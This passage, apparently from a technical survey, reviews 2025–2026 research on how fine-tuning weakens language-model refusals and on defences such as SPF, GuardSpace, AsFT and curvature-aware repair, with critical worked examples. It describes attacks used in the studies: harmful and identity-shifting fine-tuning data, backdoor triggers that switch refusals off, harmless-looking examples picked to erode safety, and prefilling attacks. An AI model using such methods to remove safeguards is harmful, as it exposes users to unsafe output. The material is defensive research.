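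The parts of steering vectors that weaken refusals can overlap, but each vector may still need its own correction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the component of a steering vector that weakens refusals. The components for three behaviours had pairwise cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Removing their average from a vector for a fourth behaviour didn't fully restore safety, but removing a component fitted to that vector did.

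Whether a subspace is separable can depend on where one intervenes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting a subspace chosen in advance out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Applying the first projection to the weight gradients instead left misalignment at 26.6%, and three ways of editing the weights after training also failed to remove it. The behaviour depended on a small subspace of the activations, but the weight changes that produced it were mostly in other directions.

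## 2025 to 2026: limiting parameter changes during fine-tuning

A repair made after fine-tuning has to separate lost safety from new learning once the update has mixed them. A defence that acts during training can correct the loss of safety as it happens, because training changes the weights in many small steps. Such a defence doesn't strictly need a subspace reserved for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace and didn't find one, although several of the newer methods assume something close to it.

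### Weighing a safety loss against a task loss

The simplest limit is to train on refusals alongside the user's data and minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − w) L_safety + w L_task

L_safety is the average of −log p over safe responses to harmful requests, and L_task is the same average over the user's examples. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and setting w = 0 trains the model only on the safe responses.

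Several defences are versions of this sum. SafeTune mixes safety examples into the user's data. Lisa, a 2024 method from Tiansheng Huang's group, alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's data. Alternation alone is unstable because each stage can undo the previous one, so Lisa adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from where the previous stage ended. A stronger penalty protects safety better but leaves less room to learn the task.

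*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tested whether one weight can suit every task. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, database queries, dialogue summaries and the detection of toxic prompts, and varied the weight for each. Their formula puts the weight, α, on the safety loss, but they report that a larger α improves task performance and harms safety. That makes sense only if α weighted the task loss, so the weights are probably swapped in either the formula or the description. As w rose, the models learned the task better and became less safe.

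The range of weights that gave a good balance was fairly wide for database queries and narrow for mathematics, and some tasks' ranges barely overlapped. A company that used one weight for all its customers would therefore make some models less safe than necessary and stop others from learning. But the team defined a good balance as a significant gain in utility with controlled damage to safety, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score on database queries from 26% to 98% but its mathematics accuracy only from 77% to 85%. Part of the difference in ranges may reflect how much the model had left to learn.

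A fixed weight also gave less protection the longer training went on. The table shows the ASR of the same Llama model after training on database queries; before training, it was 1.5%. BackdoorAlign adds a secret trigger phrase to the safety examples, and the operator later adds the same phrase to users' prompts. DeepAlign trains the model to refuse even after the opening words of a harmful answer.

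| Method | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| SafeTune | 20.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Lisa | 14.8% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| BackdoorAlign | 12.6% | 18.5% | 28.9% |
| DeepAlign | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

All four defences slowed the loss of safety, but none stopped it. After 20 passes of fine-tuning with the best defence, the model was almost as unsafe as after five passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

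### Removing the part of a step that conflicts with safety

Combining task and safety updates in a weighted sum can still reduce safety. Suppose that in a two-parameter model, a change of (−1, 3) improves task performance and a change of (1, 0) improves safety. With w = 0.8, the combined step is 0.8 × (−1, 3) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (−0.6, 2.4), which reduces safety because it lowers the first parameter.

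The same team proposed safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes the conflict instead of outvoting it. At each step, SPF computes the task gradient G_task from 64 of the user's examples and the safety gradient G_safety from a single refusal. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their cosine is zero or more, SPF takes the ordinary step. Otherwise it uses singular value decomposition to find the k strongest directions of the safety gradient, makes them the columns of U_k, and removes them from the task gradient:

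G = G_task − U_k U_kᵀ G_task

In the two-weight example, this turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3). SPF recomputes the safety direction at every step, so, unlike RESTA and Safe LoRA, it doesn't need a direction prepared in advance.

The method relies on the safety gradient being concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten strongest directions held 85% of the safety gradient's energy, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for database queries. The main directions from one refusal also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. But refusals tend to be short and alike, while math solutions and database queries vary with the question. The gradient for any short, repetitive answers might be just as concentrated, so these figures don't show that safety has a special structure.

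These are the main results after five passes over harmless data. The score for database queries measures word overlap with the correct query.

| Model and task | ASR: before / ordinary / SPF | Task score: before / ordinary / SPF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% / 7.6% / 0.0% | 76.7% / 84.9% / 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 1.5% / 28.5% / 0.0% | 26.4% / 98.3% / 98.0% |
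| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% / 29.4% / 1.8% | 28.5% / 51.5% / 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% / 14.5% / 0.3% | 70.6% / 80.9% / 80.9% |

SPF preserved nearly all of what the model learned during fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without protection. SPF increased the training time for a run on mathematics and harmful examples from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours.

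Mistral's ASR drops from 23.6% to 1.8% even though SPF never trains on the refusal and uses it only to decide what to remove. The team point out that steps that happen to favour safety go through unchanged. Steps against safety lose their unsafe part, so the model drifts toward refusing over many steps. The same drift could make it refuse harmless requests, which neither task scores nor MMLU would show.

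The team also proved that removing k of a matrix's r directions slows task learning only by a factor of about r / (r − k). With k = 10 and r = 4,096, the factor is 1.002, a slowdown of about 0.2%. But the proof treats the safety directions as random and unrelated to the task gradient, while the case for SPF rests on evidence that the two often oppose each other. If the task depends heavily on the removed directions, the slowdown could be much larger.

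Another of their results bounds the damage to safety at each step. Removing the safety gradient cancels a step's immediate effect on the safety loss, but the step can still cause damage through curvature, because the gradient changes as the weights move. This remaining damage is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. Smaller steps therefore help, though the damage can still accumulate over a long run.

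### Penalties that vary with the risk of each example

SPF applies the same rule to every example. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead hold the model back only on examples that look dangerous. Their loss for each batch is

L = (1 − β) L_task + β L_KL

where L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The weight β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

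β = 0.1 + 0.8 s

A cooking question with a risk score of 0.05 gets β = 0.14, so the model learns from it almost freely. A request for malware with a score of 0.9 gets β = 0.82, and training mostly keeps the model's behaviour as it was.

The team built two critics to supply the score. One is a linear classifier that uses the original model's activations before it writes anything. The other is a separate language model that grades written responses. Scores from both had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with human ratings.

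According to an accompanying theorem, a penalty that follows the risk is better than any constant one when training examples differ in risk. In an invented illustration, the ideal β is 0.1 for one example and 0.9 for another, and the loss is the squared error in β. The best constant is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.16 on each example, while setting β correctly for each example gives no loss. If the ideal β were 0.9 for both examples, a constant would do just as well. If the critic mixed up the two examples, the loss on each would be 0.64, four times as much as under the constant.

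The advantage therefore depends on the examples differing in risk and the scores tracking that risk. Another theorem shows that if the costs and weights vary smoothly, the harm from bad scores grows at most in proportion to their average error. Goel and colleagues note that these proofs cover simplified objectives, not the actual training of a deep network.

Their main experiments compare the adaptive penalty with constrained fine-tuning, a method by Qi and colleagues that most strongly limits changes affecting the first few tokens of a response. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests after 20 passes over each kind of data. In the backdoor attack, the model learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger phrase.

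| Training data | Model | Ordinary | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 100 identity-shifting examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 46.0% | 13.0% |

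The results on 300 harmful examples are good, but they are weak evidence that adapting the penalty helps. Every example in that set is harmful, so an accurate critic would give nearly all of them a penalty close to the maximum. A constant penalty of that strength should work about as well.

The identity-shifting results are more worrying, because Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 3.4% before training to 16.0% even with the adaptive penalty. A penalty that depends on how harmful an example looks may be too weak against this kind of data, since the examples need not look harmful.

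The penalty can also block useful safety training. The backdoor data contained 150 refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning on it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR without the trigger from 17.0% to 3.3%. With the adaptive penalty, the ASR fell only to 12.3%, possibly because a critic that reads only the request gives a refusal the same high risk score as a harmful answer. The benefit to ordinary learning is also uncertain, as Goel and colleagues report mixed utility results on Alpaca that their theory doesn't fully explain.

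### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

A low average safety loss can hide serious failures on a few requests. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose to limit the number of failures instead. For each example i in a set of safe responses, they compute Δℓᵢ, the rise in −log p since before fine-tuning. Training then has to satisfy a chance constraint:

share of examples with Δℓᵢ > τ ≤ q

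In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and q is 0.05. A rise of 0.1 means the probability of the safe response has fallen by about 10%, so at most 5% of the responses may have a larger drop.

A limit on the average Δℓᵢ can't distinguish a model that meets the constraint from one that violates it if both have the same average. Suppose there are 100 safety examples. If Δℓᵢ is 0.1 for every example, the average is 0.1 and no example exceeds τ. If Δℓᵢ is 1 for ten examples and 0 for the rest, the average is also 0.1, but 10% of the examples exceed τ, which violates the constraint.

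Training can't use the share directly, because a count jumps from one value to the next and has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each count of 0 or 1 with a ramp that is never smaller:

max(1 + 10(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0)

With τ = 0.1, however, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δℓᵢ, 0). Capping its average at 0.05 is the same as capping the average rise at 0.005, with every fall counted as zero, so at these settings the method does limit an average. It is useful that the limit is very strict and that an improvement on one request can't offset a loss on another. But the experiments can't show that counting failures works better than averaging them, because the training didn't count failures.

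The other half of the method keeps each step within the limit. Let g be the amount by which the ramp's average exceeds q, so that the model satisfies the constraint when g ≤ 0. If the ordinary step would raise g too quickly, the method subtracts just enough of g's gradient to prevent this. Suppose the task step is again (−1, 3) and g rises as the first weight falls. If g is already 0, the method changes the step to (0, 3), as SPF would. If g is still below 0, it may allow (−0.5, 3). Fine-tuning can thus reduce safety slightly, up to the limit, whereas SPF removes the conflicting part of every step.

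Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes on 1,000 examples. In their main test, half of these examples were harmful. They then gave the model 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to measure the share of responses that were harmful. For Qwen-3.5-4B trained to classify film reviews, this share was 35.0% before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Accuracy was 97.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.7% with the constraint.

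A constraint on degradation can preserve only the safety that a model starts with. As measured by the classifier, the initial safety training had made Llama-3.1-8B less safe, raising its rate of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6%. The constraint then worked as designed, keeping the rate between 77.6% and 79.4% on all three tasks, but this left the model too unsafe to deploy.

The constraint can also make the model learn much less of the task. When 5% of the training data was harmful and the task was school mathematics, Qwen-3.5-4B trained with the constraint had 39.5% accuracy and gave 38.6% harmful responses. With SafeGrad, which like SPF removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient, it had 62.3% accuracy and gave 41.5% harmful responses. The constraint therefore reduced harmful responses by about three percentage points compared with SafeGrad, but accuracy was about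 23 points lower. It also roughly doubled the time per training step.

### Limiting the direction of the update

Other methods restrict where the update may point. AsFT (anchoring safety in fine-tuning), which Shuo Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, starts from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights that Safe LoRA also uses. It penalizes the part of the update that lies outside the directions of this difference. With P as the projection onto those directions, the loss has the form

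L = L_task + λ ‖ΔW − PΔW‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that safety survives in a narrow basin around the aligned model, which is long in the alignment direction and steep on either side.

GuardSpace, the method from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts which inputs a fine-tuning update can make a layer respond to differently. If x is the signal that reaches a layer when the model reads a harmful prompt, an update ΔW to the layer's weight matrix changes its output by ΔWx. The null space is the set of updates for which this product is zero, so an update confined to it leaves the layer's response to x unchanged. If x is (1, 0), the update may change the second column of the matrix but not the first. The layer can then learn to respond differently to (0, 1), which might come from a mathematics problem.

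When the team removed GuardSpace's null-space projector, which enforces this restriction, the share of harmful responses rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 28.6%. The projector offers a much better tradeoff between safety and accuracy than shrinking the whole update usually does.

The protection is exact only for the recorded signals. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording produces a somewhat different x, and each layer can pass a slightly altered signal to the next. Coupled weight and activation constraints, a 2026 approach, restrict the weight update and penalize changes in the activations during training. Combining the two can help because a limit on weights doesn't measure how small changes add up across layers, and a limit on activations applies only to the prompts used in training, which leaves the weights free to change the response to other prompts.

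### Two opposite instructions

AsFT keeps updates along a safety-related direction, while SPF and GuardSpace keep updates away from one. Taken literally, these instructions contradict each other. But the methods obtain their directions in different ways:

| Method | Where the directions come from | What training may change |
|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Aligned weights minus unaligned weights | Mainly the part of the update along them |
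| SPF | Gradient of the loss on a refusal | Only the part outside them, when the gradients conflict |
| GuardSpace | Signals inside the model on harmful prompts | Only the response to other signals |

AsFT and GuardSpace can both be right. The simplest matrix update has the form uvᵀ, where v determines which inputs trigger the change and u determines what the change adds to the output. GuardSpace restricts v, and AsFT restricts u if its projection acts on outputs as Safe LoRA's does. An update can satisfy both restrictions if it adds an output along the alignment directions and responds only to inputs unlike those from harmful prompts.

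SPF and AsFT are harder to reconcile, because SPF also restricts outputs. Whether they conflict depends on the angle between the alignment direction and the sensitive direction. Suppose the alignment vector is (2, 0) and the task calls for an update of (1, 3). If safety is sensitive to the second weight and decreases as that weight increases, SPF removes the 3 and leaves (1, 0). A strong AsFT penalty leaves the same update. The methods agree in this case because the two directions are perpendicular.

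Now suppose the task update is (−1, 3) and lowering the first weight reduces safety. SPF changes the update to (0, 3), while AsFT pushes it toward (−1, 0), keeping the part that SPF removes. Both methods use the same direction here, so a difference in how they define it can't explain the conflict.

Penalizing only movement perpendicular to the alignment direction, as AsFT does, is plausible for small changes. Alignment training lowers the safety loss by moving along the alignment direction, and if it continues until further movement brings little benefit, the loss will be nearly flat in that direction. It can't stay flat over long distances, because subtracting the whole alignment difference restores the unaligned model. AsFT's penalty for that update is zero because the update lies entirely along the alignment direction, and the penalty, like Safe LoRA's test, ignores the update's sign.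 AsFT therefore needs something else to keep the model from moving backward, such as a short training run or a task that doesn't push it that way.

Entesari and Fazlyab ran several of these methods under one protocol, using settings from the original papers where possible. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B after training on data that was half harmful. Each cell gives the share of harmful responses, then task accuracy. SaLoRA computes a safety direction before training and removes it from every gradient.

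| Method | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% / 94.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% / 97.3% | 63.7% / 63.3% |
| AsFT | 37.1% / 95.2% | 34.8% / 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% / 95.2% | 35.8% / 13.5% |
| SaLoRA | 54.0% / 97.5% | 65.6% / 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% / 96.7% | 49.5% / 54.2% |
| Lisa | 48.9% / 96.8% | 53.2% / 29.0% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% / 95.7% | 36.0% / 26.7% |

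When fine-tuned on mathematics, the model stayed as safe as before with AsFT but learned nothing, while with SaLoRA it learned the task fully but got no safety protection. The most likely reason is that the two methods restrict the update by different amounts. AsFT penalizes all changes outside the alignment directions, which may include most of the changes mathematics requires, while SaLoRA removes so little of the update that training can avoid the restriction. Testing whether the direction itself matters would require comparing each method with a version that restricts the update by the same amount along random directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues did for projections after training.

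SafeGrad's developers ran these tests of rival methods, and their own result on mathematics is uncertain. The accuracy of 26.7% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 11 points, and elsewhere they report 14.0% for the same method and model. Lisa's trade-off is more clearly suboptimal, since SafeGrad was both safer and far more accurate on mathematics. SafeGrad compares the two gradients at every step, while AsFT and SaLoRA fix their directions before training, and these can become outdated as the weights change.

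## 2026: why a limit set at the start of training can stop working

A defence that fixes its safety directions before training relies on those directions staying correct until training ends. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton University challenge this assumption with a mathematical argument that fine-tuning can start at right angles to every direction that matters for safety and still curve into those directions later. They call the resulting damage "structurally inevitable". Their proof doesn't support a claim that strong, but an example with two weights is enough to show that the mechanism can occur.

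### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the probabilities of a model's answers. IRR used it to score weights one at a time. Scoring whole directions requires the full matrix:

F = average over prompts and answers of s sᵀ

Here s is the gradient of log p(answer | prompt), which lists how fast the log-probability changes with each weight. The entries on the diagonal of F are the scores that IRR used, and the other entries record how pairs of weights act together. For a small change Δθ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after is approximately

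½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with Fisher values of 100 and 1. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same change to the second gives 0.005. If the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are safe ones, the first weight is a sensitive direction.

Springer and colleagues define safety as the average log-probability of ideal answers, and assume that the aligned model already gives exactly those answers. The loss of safety then equals the divergence, and no change to the weights can make the model safer. Real models don't meet this assumption. SPF, for example, left Mistral much safer than it was before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues give a weaker assumption in the appendix, but it also rules out any small weight change that would improve safety.

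### How a harmless start can turn harmful

In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If 1,000 directions out of three billion were sensitive, a random update would have, on average, one three-millionth of its squared length in them. Fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety far more than such a small overlap would explain, so its updates can't be random.

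The simplest explanation is that the task pushes the weights along sensitive directions from the first step. The developers of SPF found that task and safety gradients often oppose each other, which fits this explanation. In that case the movement grows in proportion to the training time t, and the loss of safety grows as t². Springer and colleagues accept that this happens, but they are more interested in tasks that look safe at the start. Their theory requires three conditions, which they call the alignment instability condition:

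1. **Few sensitive directions.** Nearly all the Fisher information lies in a small number of directions, and each of these has a Fisher value of at least λ.
2. **A perpendicular start.** The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions. If P is the projection onto them, the length of Pg is at most a small number ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. In symbols, ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

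The product Hg measures how the gradient changes along the path. P keeps the part of that change in the sensitive directions, and F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its Fisher value, so sharper directions count for more.

For an example, let a be a sensitive weight with a Fisher value of 1, and b a weight that doesn't affect safety. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −b + 0.02ab

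At the start, raising b lowers the loss and changing a doesn't affect it, so the gradient is perpendicular to the sensitive direction. Once b is positive, lowering a also reduces the loss because of the product ab. Gradient descent raises b by about one unit per unit of time and lowers a at a rate of about 0.02b, so by time t, a has fallen by about 0.01t². That is 0.01 at t = 1 and 1 at t = 10.

The general derivation has the same steps. With very small training steps, the change in the weights after time t is approximately

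θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Projection onto the sensitive directions removes almost all of the first term, because the start is perpendicular. The second term remains, so the Fisher-weighted drift is at least γt²/2. The loss of safety is half the square of that drift:

½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the example γ is 0.02, which gives these values:

| Training time t | Drift in the sensitive weight | Loss of safety |
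|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

A loss of 0.5 means the typical probability of an ideal answer has fallen by about 39%. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, compared with 4 when the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The damage therefore stays too small to notice for a while and then grows quickly, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

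### Is the damage inevitable?

The corollary gives the loss as proportional to λγ²t⁴, but the factor λ doesn't follow from the definitions, because γ already includes the Fisher weighting. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴ and no λ. If the Fisher value of a were 4 instead of 1, γ would be 0.04 and the loss at t = 10 would be 2, but multiplying by λ = 4 again would give 8. Including λ would be correct if γ measured the bend without Fisher weighting, as it seems to in the paper's informal summary.

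The error term is a more serious problem. The formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is an approximation, and the proof allows it an error proportional to t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can cancel the whole bound. If the error were as large as 0.001t³, it would be 1 at t = 10, twice the predicted loss. The bound would then not guarantee any damage until after t = 20, when the approximation might no longer hold.

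This gap matters because the sensitive directions can turn as the weights change. Keep the same fine-tuning loss, but suppose the loss of safety is

½ (a + 0.01b²)²

At the start, only a is sensitive. All three conditions hold and γ is still 0.02, so the predicted loss at t = 10 is 0.5. By then b has risen to about 10 and a has fallen to about −1. The sum in the brackets is about −1 + 1 = 0, and the actual loss is about 0.00005. The path bent into the direction that was sensitive at the start, but the sensitive direction also turned, and the two effects cancelled.

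A fixed limit fails in this model. A defence that found the sensitive direction before training would hold a at 0, but the second weight, b, would still rise to 10. The sum would then be 1 and the loss of safety would be 0.5. If the defence recalculated the direction at every step, it would let a fall as b rose, and the loss would stay near zero.

Springer and colleagues discuss directions that turn in an appendix. They treat the turn as a correction of strength ρ and say the t⁴ law still holds only if γ exceeds ρ. But by their formula, γ would have to exceed 2ρ, because the drift is at least (γ/2 − ρ)t², ignoring smaller terms.

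The theorem also covers ordinary fine-tuning, with no safety constraint. If a defence removes all movement along the starting directions, the t² drift in those directions can't occur, whatever the curvature. Such a defence can still fail if the directions turn during training, but the proof doesn't show how much damage this does. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a reason why null-space projections like GuardSpace's fail, except for projections that are updated during training.

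"Inevitable" is therefore too strong. The argument applies only near the starting weights and only when all three conditions hold, and even then the proof has a gap. The argument is still a good reason to distrust a safety check made only before training, and to be careful with AsFT, SaLoRA and other methods that use fixed directions. It is a weaker objection to SPF, which recalculates its safety gradient at every step, although curvature can still cause some damage within a step.

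### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails to test whether a few directions hold most of the Fisher information. The full Fisher matrix for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix would have 16.8 million rows, so they used random projections to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The resulting Fisher values fell steeply after the largest few, in every layer and type of matrix. This supports the first condition, but part of the drop is automatic, because an average over 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero Fisher values, however many directions matter.

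They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an **overlap score** for each update:

OS = vᵀ F v

Here v is the compressed update to one weight matrix. The score is twice the loss of safety that the Fisher approximation predicts. The table shows the harmfulness of responses to 520 AdvBench requests, graded from 1 to 5 by Gemini-2.5-Flash. The selected Alpaca examples come from earlier research that used gradients to find harmless-looking examples likely to damage safety.

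| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
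| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the harmful examples and the two kinds of bad advice from the ordinary datasets. It didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, although these made both models much more harmful. This failure matters because a person or filter reading the data could catch bad medical advice, while the selected Alpaca examples look harmless. Mathematics also scored like the safe datasets, yet full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 after risky financial advice.

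The team say the score can assess risk before deployment from the dataset and a Fisher matrix calculated in advance. But the formula uses the finished update, so someone has to fine-tune the model first, and the score can then save them only a safety test. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so part of the separation between datasets could come from how far each one moves the weights.

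Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that the intruder dimensions Shuttleworth and colleagues found might shift the model's main directions and make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. This explanation is plausible but untested. Two of the LoRA runs left LLaMA with a harmfulness of 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training, so fine-tuning didn't always damage safety.

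None of these experiments tests the t⁴ law. The main text and appendices don't measure γ or track whether the loss of safety grows sixteenfold when t doubles. A high overlap score at the end of training can't show whether the weights moved along sensitive directions from the start or curved into them later. The team calls the necessary calculation computationally prohibitive, but calculating γ requires only the product Hg, not the whole Hessian, which is impossible to store for a large model. One can estimate Hg by comparing the gradients before and after a small step.

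The measurements by Wang and colleagues come closer to testing the theory, but they fit it only in part. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the model drifted quickly towards the danger directions at first and then slowed, whereas drift proportional to t² would start slowly and speed up. The fast early drift suggests that the task gradient already had a component in those directions. With Alpaca, raising the number of examples from 3,000 to 50,000 increased the final drift only from about 8 to 12.

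Most of the safety loss in the Dolly run came late, after the drift had slowed. The t⁴ law predicts this, but so does a safety basin, where safety holds until the drift reaches a certain distance. Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly over its training on Alpaca. These results can't refute the law, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA and took their danger directions from training on harmful answers, not from Fisher information.

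### Using curvature to repair a model

A repair made after training can use the curvature measured at the model's final weights, so it doesn't depend on predicting the path the weights take during training. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) use this curvature to preserve task performance while pushing the model away from harmful text.

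They start from the claim that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's safety structure in place. To test this, they measured the loss on each example in several datasets before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two losses was 0.85 to 0.995 for harmful content and −0.47 to 0.86 for other data. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all examples equally. If the losses on three harmful texts fall from 2, 4 and 6 to 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though every text has become more probable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation after LoRA was 0.995, yet in the main safety test LoRA raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%. The high correlation suggests that a small repair may be enough, but it doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests as it did before.

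The repair tries to raise the loss on harmful text while limiting the rise in the task loss. Its basic step is

Δθ = H_task⁻¹ g_harm

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H_task is the Hessian of the task loss. Suppose g_harm is (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second. The step is then proportional to (0.1, 10), so nearly all the change goes into the weight that the task hardly depends on. The team estimate the inverse Hessian from about ten recorded steps and the gradient changes they caused. They repeat the estimate at the start of each of three rounds, so the repair doesn't depend on curvature from before fine-tuning.

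The next table gives the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, followed by the loss on the fine-tuning task, Dolly. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4% / 1.9 | 0.0% / 3.6 | 0.0% / 2.5 |
| LoRA | 25.5% / 1.2 | 24.7% / 1.2 | 21.4% / 1.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% / 1.3 | not tested | 0.0% / 1.2 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% / 1.2 | 3.4% / 1.2 | 0.0% / 1.1 |
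| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0% / 1.3 | 1.5% / 1.4 | 0.0% / 1.3 |

The repair restored most of the lost safety in Llama-3.1 and Qwen and kept most of what they had learned. Llama-3.1 scored 76.5% on mathematics after the repair, compared with 72.4% after plain LoRA. On Llama-2, SaLoRA did better than the repair by the two measures in the table, because it was just as safe and had a lower task loss.

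The best evidence that curvature helps is a comparison with plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on harmful text without accounting for the task's curvature. With a similar limit on the size of the update, 24.5% of Llama-3.1's responses were still harmful after gradient ascent, compared with 3.0% after the curvature-aware repair. Gradient ascent raised the loss on harmful text more than the repair did, so making that text improbable wasn't enough to restore safe responses. The utility scores in this comparison are less reliable. The fine-tuned model's scores match the repaired model's scores in the main results, so some rows may have been mixed up.

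The repair worked less well after full fine-tuning, lowering harmful responses from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2. The refusals it restored were also easy to get around. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 continued harmfully in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA and 47.4% before fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues didn't report over-refusal, which could easily increase when a method pushes a model away from harmful text.

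The whole procedure took 18.5 minutes for Llama-2, compared with 14.3 minutes for plain LoRA, and used 48.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 22.0. The true time may be longer, because a separate breakdown lists about seven minutes for each round of repair, or about 21 minutes for three rounds.

### A Fisher-style penalty for guard models

A penalty applied during training can also adjust as the model changes. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. Companies may fine-tune a guard model for their own field, and if that weakens it, harmful requests can reach every system it protects.

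The team recorded each guard's activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts before training, some of them repeats, and used singular value decomposition to find 32 safety directions per layer. They then fine-tuned the guard with this loss:

L = L_task + λ × (weighted squared change in activations along the safety directions)

In this formula, λ sets the strength of the penalty. It rises when the task and safety gradients conflict and falls when they agree. The team describe the weights on the directions as Fisher information and update them every 50 steps. However, the formula averages the squared activation along each direction and contains no gradient of the model's answers, so the weights measure how large the activations are rather than how sensitive safety is to them. For example, a direction with activations near 5 gets a weight of about 25 before rescaling, even if moving along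 it wouldn't change any verdict.

The penalty also adapts less than it appears to. The directions it protects stay fixed, so if fine-tuning changed which directions are sensitive, the penalty would still protect the old ones. Smoothing limits the change in λ to 2.5% every 20 steps.

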